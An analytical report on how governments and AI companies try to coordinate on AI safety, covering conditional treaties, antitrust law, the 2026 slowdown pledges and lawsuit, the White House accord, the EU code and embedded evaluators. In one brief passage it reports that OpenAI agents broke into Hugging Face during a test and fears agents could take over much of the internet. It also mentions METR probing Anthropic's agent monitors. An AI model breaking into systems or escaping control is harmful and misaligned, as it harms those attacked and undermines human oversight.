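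Retaliation could be weaker or stronger between governments than in the laboratory. Players in the MBA game lost nothing by punishing the employer, while a government that retaliates may lose cooperation it values. But a government carrying out a safety standard makes many small decisions that outsiders can hardly check, such as how much time inspectors get or how fully a company answers their questions. A government that felt cornered could comply with the letter of an agreement and still make it nearly useless. This makes expiring offers riskier for an AI standard than for a one-off exchange.

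### Conditional offers and entry-into-force thresholds

Two governments may each be willing to act if the other does, but still do nothing because neither wants to go first. Conditional promises can solve this if some mechanism makes both take effect together. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, argue that the Paris climate agreement has suffered because most of its pledges are unconditional, which lets countries benefit from others' cuts without making their own.

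Many treaties make this kind of conditional offer, in which a government that ratifies isn't bound until enough others have ratified too. In an invented example, ten countries consider a testing standard. A country that adopts it loses 5 points, and each adoption gives all ten countries 1 point. A country that adopts the standard alone has a net loss of 4 points, but if all ten adopt it, each has a net gain of 5.

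If the treaty starts with six members, each gains 1 point. If any member left, the treaty would end and its gain would return to 0, so all six stay. The four outsiders get 6 points each without joining, and any one of them that joined would get only 2. The treaty therefore tends to stop growing at its threshold. A threshold of ten would prevent this free riding, but it would give every country a veto, as consensus does.

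The threshold can be a number of countries, as in the Council of Europe's AI convention, or a list of names, as in the nuclear test ban treaty. It can also be a share of the problem that members account for. The Paris agreement needed 55 parties that produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The United States and China ratified it together in September 2016, and it took effect two months later. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold for computing power used in training. Because so much of that power is in the United States, a high threshold would let Washington block the treaty, while a low one would let it take effect without the United States.

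### The EU's 30% offer

The EU made one of the best-known conditional offers before the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009. Its leaders had agreed in 2007 to cut emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2020, whatever others did. They offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately", according to EUbusiness.

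TerraDaily's *EU cools rhetoric on deeper unilateral emissions cuts* reported that the other major industrialised powers did not reciprocate at Copenhagen. The following month, Reuters (2010) described an informal European Commission paper that found the conditions had not been met, particularly because the United States and Russia had offered too little. The United States had offered to cut emissions by about 17% from 2005 levels, which was only about 4% below 1990 levels.

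The EU kept its offer open. It repeated both the 20% commitment and the conditional 30% in a draft letter to the UN's top climate official, according to Insurance Journal's *European Union Maintains Current Carbon Emissions Offer* (2010). Ed Miliband, then the British climate secretary, said that keeping the offer sent "a strong signal to the world", the environmental news site edie reported. Keeping it also meant that other governments lost nothing by waiting. In the example of countries A and B, the EU's offer had a *q* close to 1.

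In May 2010 the European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) again found that the conditions were "clearly not met". It also calculated that the recession had made deeper cuts cheaper. The EU had expected the 20% cut to cost at least €70 billion in 2020, and the Commission now estimated that the full 30% would cost €81 billion. But French and German ministers opposed moving to 30% without comparable commitments from other major economies, and the EU never adopted the higher target for 2020. In 2014 it agreed on an unconditional cut of 40% by 2030. Even without a deal, its emissions in 2020 were roughly 30% below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic.

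One weakness was the vague condition. "Comparable" could mean equal percentages, costs or effort, and the EU itself judged whether others had met the condition. The reward was also small. The extra ten percentage points amounted to roughly 1% of the world's emissions, which gave other governments only a modest reason to change their energy policies. Underdal and colleagues (2012), in *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, similarly estimated that a cut by one major emitter lowers the cost of cuts for the others and so widens the range of possible agreement, but probably not enough to change their policies much. Domestic politics favoured powerful groups that stood to lose.

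Experiments give some support to this explanation. Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments*, had groups of one leader and three followers contribute to a common fund. The leader's conditional promise could raise contributions if it was credible or if carrying it out made a large difference to the followers. Neither factor had a significant effect when the leader took a disproportionate share of the gains.

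Conditional offers may not change public opinion abroad. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) surveyed more than 10,000 people in major emitting countries about hypothetical pledges by other governments. Conditional pledges did not increase the cuts that people wanted from their own country. Unconditional pledges did, but only slightly and only if they were more ambitious than what the respondent already favoured. But the study measured voters' reactions, and a negotiator who understands the offer might respond differently.

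### A conditional treaty on AI safety

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty whose condition depends on the technology itself. Governments would agree now to pause the development of a model if tests show that its risks are unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and they write that it would need the United States and China as members to be effective.

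The trigger has two stages. First, the treaty would cover any model that takes more than a set amount of computing to train. Earlier proposals put this limit anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, and Scholefield and colleagues would let a network of government AI safety institutes choose the number. These institutes, or other public bodies, would then test each covered model during its development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure development paused.

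Conditional offers are attractive because governments don't have to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a pause takes 20 points from a country and prevents a loss of 60 if the danger is real. A worried government thinks there is a 50% chance that it is, and a sceptical one thinks 10%. An unconditional pause is worth 10 points to the worried government but −14 to the sceptical one, which refuses. If the treaty instead requires a pause only when a perfect test finds danger, it is worth 20 points to the worried government and 4 to the sceptical one, so both sign.

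The main objection is that no such test exists. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a question's wording can change a model's results, and that testers can't foresee every dangerous capability. They cite the British institute's own view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If the test in the example misses half of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 20% of the safe ones, the treaty is still worth 8 points to the worried government, but its value to the sceptic falls to −1.6. At that miss rate, the sceptic would sign only if the false-alarm rate were below 11%.

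The proposal also leaves a gap between two standards of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, but the duty to pause arises if they "determine" that it isn't. With today's tests, an institute often won't be able to reach either conclusion. If development then continues, the treaty may do little until the danger is obvious. If development stops, the treaty is nearly a general ban, which the sceptic would have refused.

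Choosing the judge is just as delicate. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country, so they would have to recognise each other's results. Washington would have to accept a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese model was safe, perhaps while an American institute was telling an American company to stop. Each state would also be responsible for enforcement, so the government with the most to lose from a pause would have to impose it.

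Governments could reduce the dispute by agreeing in advance on which results would count as proof. Scholefield and colleagues discuss researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to start with a result that would persuade almost anyone and design practical tests from there. One such result would be a controlled trial showing that a model enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Each government would then know what it was signing. But a trigger that persuades everyone may come late, and it would cover only the dangers that negotiators had thought of.

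Some parts of the proposal don't depend on such a verdict. Outside auditors could already examine how well companies protect their models, cloud providers could report who is using large amounts of computing power, and companies could report incidents. Scholefield and colleagues recommend starting with these measures, partly because they expect governments may accept a stronger treaty only after seeing concrete harm.

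## Why do talks between AI companies stall?

A treaty to pause dangerous models needs governments to sign it, but the companies that develop the models could slow down without one. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said publicly that the industry should slow down. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed some of their work, but the four companies had announced no joint limit.

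### How companies differ from governments

A company can commit itself faster than a government can. Its chief executive may need the board's approval for a major contract but doesn't have to persuade a legislature. But the person who speaks for a company may not control the decision. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, for example, so its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, can't commit all of Alphabet by himself.

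Companies can also use the courts to enforce an agreement. In the earlier example of a three-year limit on training, cheating that goes unnoticed for two years brings 24 points more than complying. Two companies could write damages of 25 points into a contract, which would make cheating worse than complying. But an agreement between competitors to slow down may break competition law, and courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts. Under EU law, agreements that break competition law are automatically void. A company that broke the agreement could therefore defend itself by arguing that the agreement was illegal.

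Directors' duties to shareholders seldom rule out a delay, because American courts give directors wide discretion over business decisions. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Much of the pressure against delay comes from the stock market. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A listing can make a promise more credible, since investors can sue a public company that misleads them, but it also gives the company more owners who may want it to move faster.

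A company can also change hands. Musk's xAI is now SpaceXAI, part of his rocket company. A buyer normally takes over a company's contracts but can drop its voluntary pledges.

Secrecy makes talks harder for companies as well as governments. An AI company's secrets include the methods that make its product better than a rival's. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that AI companies have not given outside evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect intellectual property. Companies, unlike governments, may also break the law if they reassure each other by revealing their training plans.

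Regulators can impose or forbid the measures that companies are negotiating, so how a company views the prospect of no deal depends on what it expects politicians to do. A company that expects a strict law may accept a milder common standard now, while one that expects no law can go on as before.

Finally, companies have little power over rivals outside the talks. Governments can restrict exports to a country that refuses to cooperate, while companies can only ask governments to do so. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that if only American companies slowed down, Chinese models would catch up and pose the danger instead. New rivals can also appear at home. Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and researchers who disliked a slowdown could do the same.

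### Anthropic's changed pledge

A company could avoid the problem of illegal agreements by making a promise on its own. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued.

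An invented example shows why the size of the lead matters. Suppose a company has promised to pause for six weeks, and the pause is worth 10 points to it because it lowers the risk of an accident. The company loses 1 point for each week of the pause while it is ahead, and 4 points for each week after a rival overtakes it. With a ten-week lead, it loses only 6 points, so it does better to keep its promise. With a two-week lead, it loses 2 points in the first two weeks and 16 in the next four, so it does better to break the promise. It breaks even with a lead of just under five weeks.

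The company therefore keeps its word until competition gets close, which is probably when haste is most dangerous. A conditional pledge at least makes the exception public. But if every company promised to pause only when it had a significant lead, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would.

Anthropic has since shown that competition leaves a company some room to delay work alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he called the delay of at least six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic continued smaller experiments in the meantime and had released two new models in November. Six weeks is also short compared with the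 extra year or two that Amodei has said would greatly reduce the risk.

### The September call to slow down

Amodei (2026) set out his first plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. His phrase "pacing the frontier" linked to a letter that AI company employees had issued in July. He wanted to act now because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the website Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

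His plan had three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, including China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. He wrote that the second would need government support because some forms of coordination were "legally challenging".

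The replies came within hours. Altman agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and promised to match the pledge on evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis also posted his support, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. None of the reported replies included a specific amount of computing power, level of capability or period of delay.

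Companies, like governments, can hold out for better terms, but these companies had not yet proposed any. They had agreed on a direction when agreeing was easy and perhaps useful. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and an analyst told TheWrap that investors were being asked to pay for its credibility on safety. But Altman said he would delay OpenAI's share sale because of the safety concerns, which is harder to explain as marketing.

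The American government did not offer the support the second step required. Donald Trump said that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen, and that whoever won with AI would win. Amodei's request for a limited waiver of competition law met resistance in Congress and among regulators, and some smaller technology companies feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest ones (PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*).

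Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a law or an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### The suit against the four companies

On 18 September four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the four competitors agreed to improve their products more slowly. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs claim that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

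According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' own statements, not on leaked emails or secret meetings. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

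The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are false. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege facts suggesting an agreement, because competitors often act alike for their own reasons. "Dario is right" is weak evidence that Musk promised to do anything. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes contact between three of the companies. Much depends on what those companies discussed, since joint work on safeguards would be much easier to defend than a shared timetable for releasing models.

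The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, which means estimating how good the models would have been without a slowdown. Even a small loss per person could add up, because victims of Sherman Act violations can recover three times their damages. In a hypothetical case where ten million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, the companies would owe $360 million.

The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. SpaceXAI has since tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move the claims against it to arbitration, a private procedure outside the courts. On 27 October the plaintiffs asked the judge to refuse (Koenig, 2026). That dispute is about who should hear the claims, not whether the companies broke the law. No ruling on it is known, and the other three companies are not known to have answered the main allegations.

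### What competition law allows

The companies' legal risk depends on how they cooperate. The table gives the usual legal position for three kinds of cooperation, though courts have not yet applied it to a slowdown in AI.

| Kind of cooperation | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety information | Usually lawful, unless it reveals commercial plans | Much the same; an exchange of future plans can be illegal in itself |
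| Setting a common standard | Courts weigh its benefits to competition against the harm | Normally lawful if the process is open and transparent, compliance is voluntary and access is fair |
| Agreeing to limit output | Often illegal whatever the motive | Illegal unless the agreement meets four conditions for an exemption |

AI companies can probably share a list of tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards without raising competition concerns. In 2014 the American competition agencies said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise such concerns, and warnings about dangerous AI behaviour are similar. Sharing when a company expects to finish training its next model is riskier, because rivals could use the date to adjust their own pace.

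A common standard can turn into a limit on output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a rule under which a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer continued. This is close to an ordinary standard if each company decides for itself what to do after a failed test, but if they all promise to stop, they have agreed to limit output under some conditions.

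American courts judge most standards under the "rule of reason", which lets companies defend an agreement by pointing to its benefits for competition. Price-fixing and plain agreements to restrict output are illegal "per se", meaning courts condemn them without weighing their benefits. Holland & Knight warns that a joint slowdown could be illegal per se. Companies would run less risk if they invested together in safety research while each set its own timetable.

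Good intentions are a weak defence. In the 1970s an American engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The plaintiffs in *Buist* make essentially the same point about AI. The companies could reply that they want to compete more safely rather than stop competing, but a fixed limit on progress would make that harder to argue.

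EU law gives them more room. The EU's treaty expressly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", but allows an exemption if an agreement improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only the restrictions it needs and leaves real competition. In 1999 the European Commission exempted an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, which reduced both electricity bills and pollution. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. (Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.)

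An AI slowdown would keep some harmful products off the market, as the washing-machine agreement did, and hold back a technology, as the diesel agreement did. To get an exemption, companies would have to show that AI users gain enough from greater safety to make up for waiting longer for better models. An EU exemption would not protect the companies from a lawsuit in California.

A waiver from the US government might not protect AI companies from competition suits. The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue. Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve some voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against competition suits. Nobody has tested whether an agreement to slow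 AI development would qualify.

Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. Competition law can therefore explain why they have not agreed on a joint speed limit, but not why they would fail to share warnings or write common tests. Even for the speed limit, it is hard to know whether the law is holding a company back or giving it a convenient excuse. A company that wanted to go ahead could ask for a business review letter on a specific plan.

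### The proposals of 30 November

In November Amodei turned to Congress. The change made legal sense because American companies may lobby for a law even if it would restrict competition, a protection that dates from a 1961 Supreme Court decision. A law would also cover rivals that would not cooperate voluntarily, which is the reason he gave in September for calling regulation the most effective method, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

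Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* sets them out:

- Companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
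- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.
- A regulator could stop the training or release of a model that passed a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

Anthropic has introduced a 14-day waiting period of its own on a trial basis, but Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait four to six times as long. The gap gives a rough idea of how much further a company may go when its rivals have to do the same, although Anthropic may also want to try a short wait first.

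Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay a few hours later. They called for flexible limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human abilities) could surpass people. Even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursued the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it.

Both proposals accept that companies should not develop AI as fast as they can. The clearest difference is that Amodei's waiting period would limit speed, while Altman and Brockman would limit how capable AI becomes. Amodei's fifth element is closer to their idea, but it would let a company continue once its safeguards had caught up.

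The choice between a waiting period and a cap could affect which company stays ahead. Suppose two companies each develop a new generation of models every four months, and one is three months ahead. If both have to wait an extra 75 days per generation, the leader stays three months ahead. If a law stops both at the next generation, the follower catches up three months after the leader gets there. A leader would therefore tend to prefer a waiting period and a follower a cap, even if both cared equally about safety. There is no public evidence that either company chose its proposal for this reason, but it could become a reason to hold out once they discuss numbers.

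They also disagree about the role of law. Amodei sees it mainly as a way to bind companies that would otherwise refuse to comply, while Altman has treated it as a useful addition to what companies do voluntarily. UA.News quotes Amodei as writing that the only way to ensure widespread compliance is "to enshrine it in law". He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework in June, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. In September, Altman welcomed such a framework but insisted that OpenAI could act without one, according to Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

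The proposals came after the Democrats had won the midterm elections decisively, which made a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders also have a stricter bill, which would ban superintelligent AI permanently (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might get ahead and that companies can build AI safely. A company that takes the ban seriously has more reason to support a moderate law, but no company can promise its rivals that Congress will pass the version they agreed on.

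### Do safety rules protect large companies?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", Semafor reported. Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. On this view, Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI to win rules that it can afford and smaller competitors can't. Sacks also objected that the company was using Democratic-led states such as California to bring in regulation.

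Anthropic's main reply is that the rules it supports exempt small companies. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety procedures, according to 404 Media. The federal framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that these developers would be covered only if they also had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

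This answers the objection for most start-ups but not for a company that is just large enough to compete with the leaders. Suppose audits and evaluators cost every covered company $50 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.1% for one with $50 billion. Legislators could reduce the difference by making fees rise with revenue. Raising the threshold would also help smaller rivals, but it would exempt more capable models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is already below Anthropic's proposed threshold. Anthropic wants to review the criteria every year and eventually base them on what models can do.

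The economic argument also applies among large companies. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) sees Amodei's plan as an attempt to raise rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks the government to impose it on everyone else. The newspaper argues that Anthropic plays both roles in what the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal liquor sellers and the preachers who both gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales.

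Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race when it asked everyone to slow down. Anthropic's interest in the result doesn't make the danger less real, and an unselfish company in the same position might propose the same rules. But that interest gives others a good reason not to let the leading companies write the limits. Under a private agreement with a waiver, the companies that gain from a slowdown would decide how long it lasts and who has to follow it. A legislature could hear from smaller rivals and customers before setting the same limits, although the largest companies would lobby it too.

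## Which procedures work on companies?

Since 2024, the leading AI companies have accepted several commitments that came with deadlines or advantages for them, but they have not agreed to jointly limit how fast they develop AI. Companies that ignored these commitments usually lost little unless the deadline was legally binding.

### The Seoul deadline

At the Seoul summit of May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to set out which risks it would consider intolerable, how it would measure them and what it would do as a model came close to them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below an intolerable level. The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, announced the commitments but could not penalise a company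 that missed the deadline.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, provides an independent list of companies with published policies. In February 2025, according to its *Updates*, these included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All eight had signed in Seoul, so at least half of the original signatories met the deadline in some form. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the deadline can explain at most five of the eight. The other five published theirs within weeks of the Paris summit, much as bargainers in laboratory experiments tend to agree in the last seconds before a deadline.

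The frameworks only partly met the terms. xAI published a draft that covered only future models, then took about six months to publish the revision it had promised within three. Each company set its own thresholds without needing outside approval, and could change its framework after the deadline. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, which moved it away from what it had accepted in Seoul, again without a penalty.

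California has since passed a law requiring large developers to publish a safety framework. The public can hold a company to that framework, but the company may use a different document to guide its decisions. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law and kept its own policy.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

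1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies are also to meet and set common standards. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so six companies could carry out very different audits and all comply.

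More than two months later, on 3 December, administration officials met the companies and set dates. The White House statement, as CNA (2026) reported it, gives two:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for the controls. It "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

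Neither date has passed yet. Companies can more easily excuse missing the January board review than the other date, because they only promised to aim for it. The public can also check whether a company has hired an auditor more easily than whether its minimum standards are any good.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that misses a date might still face consequences under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer and competition law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman is also a vice chair of the administration's AI task force. If a company advertises an audit that never takes place, it could be deceiving its customers. The FTC is not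 known to have said it would use the accord this way.

Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public (InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026)). At least one company could easily do so even if each is likely to keep its promises. If each of the six companies had an independent 90% chance of keeping them, the chance that all six would is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If a law raised each company's chance to 98%, the chance for all six would be 89%.

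The December date requires little new from Anthropic and OpenAI, since both had already brought in outside evaluators by November. OpenAI also has a board safety committee, chaired by Zico Kolter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit parent, reports that Kolter has said the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. Nobody outside knows when or why, but his account suggests that the accord's fourth layer can have real power if the committee is willing to use it. The accord's dates may matter more for the other four companies, whose arrangements are less well known.

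The December deadline also gives a company that still needs an auditor less time to argue about what the auditor may publish, which should help the few groups able to inspect a frontier model. But each company chooses its own auditor, so it can go to a firm that asks for less.

An Illinois law sets a firmer date than the accord. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A company can meet the accord's December date just by hiring someone, without completing an audit. Companies may also have time to solve some practical problems before 2028. In a pilot that MINT Research describes, for example, Google could not see the outside evaluator's test questions, so it could not have trained a model to pass them.

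### The EU code of practice

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied rules to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act states these rules only in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, and companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

The code was due by the end of April 2025. If it wasn't ready by 2 August, the Act allowed the EU to write the rules itself, as CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* explained that January. Companies would then have faced binding rules instead of a text they had helped to write. The drafters published the code on 10 July, about ten weeks late but 23 days before the relevant rules in the Act began to apply.

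The drafters spent the winter trading concessions. According to CSIS, companies made up only about a fifth of the participants, and many considered the first draft too burdensome. Under the second draft, reporting a serious incident would not count as admitting wrongdoing, and companies would need outside assessors before releasing a model only in limited cases. But the second draft would also have made companies review their safety frameworks every six months instead of every year. CSIS warned that a code written against the industry would have no legitimacy, since companies could prove their compliance in some other way.

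Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI got a simpler way to show compliance with the AI Act and a lenient first year. The Commission said that until August 2026 it would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments just because they hadn't carried them all out immediately. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it had to show compliance with the rules on transparency and copyright in other ways. Dividing the code into chapters let xAI commit to the safety rules despite its objections to the rest.

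Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. Signing the code doesn't protect a company from a fine, but the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. As of December 2026, the Commission isn't known to have fined anyone under these rules, and Meta isn't known to have signed the code.

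Companies could still sign late, because the Act sets no closing date for joining the code. A company that joined in February 2026 got six months of lenient treatment, and one that joined after August got none but could use the code to show compliance like any other signatory. Only the year of lenient treatment expired, so the code was not truly an expiring offer.

The delay before fines even gave companies a reason to wait before signing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company loses 2 points a month by following the code. Signing brings it 1 point a month before fines are possible and 3 afterwards, because signing may then also reduce a fine. A company that signs at the beginning has a net loss of 12 points in the first year, while one that waits until August 2026 avoids that loss and gains just as much afterwards. If lenient treatment halves the burden in the first year, a company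 that signs early breaks even for that year. Leniency therefore removes the reason to wait but doesn't add much reason to sign early.

A true expiring offer would have given early signatories something latecomers could never get, such as a vote on future versions of the code. That might have persuaded more companies to sign in 2025, but it would also have given companies that missed the deadline less reason to join later, which is a poor result for a safety standard meant to cover everyone.

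### The pledges to admit evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators employee-like access at Anthropic. They are meant to check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Altman replied that OpenAI would "do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

Neither promise was conditional on the other. Amodei asked governments to require the same of other companies but did not make Anthropic's commitment conditional on that. Altman set no date and did not say what "employee-like access" would include. If OpenAI fell short, Anthropic's commitment would still stand, and OpenAI would lose only some of its reputation.

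Both companies had worked with evaluators before. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. But the companies had kept considerable control. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, and METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the evaluation.

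Publication was also the main dispute after the pledges. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had reportedly softened.

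### What Anthropic has done

A week later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may object to these in public without revealing the redacted content.

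Customer data, confidential legal advice and the design of the models remain off limits to the evaluators. Anthropic worries that design details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it can share them when the issue is important enough. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the embedded team must not share what it learns, even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

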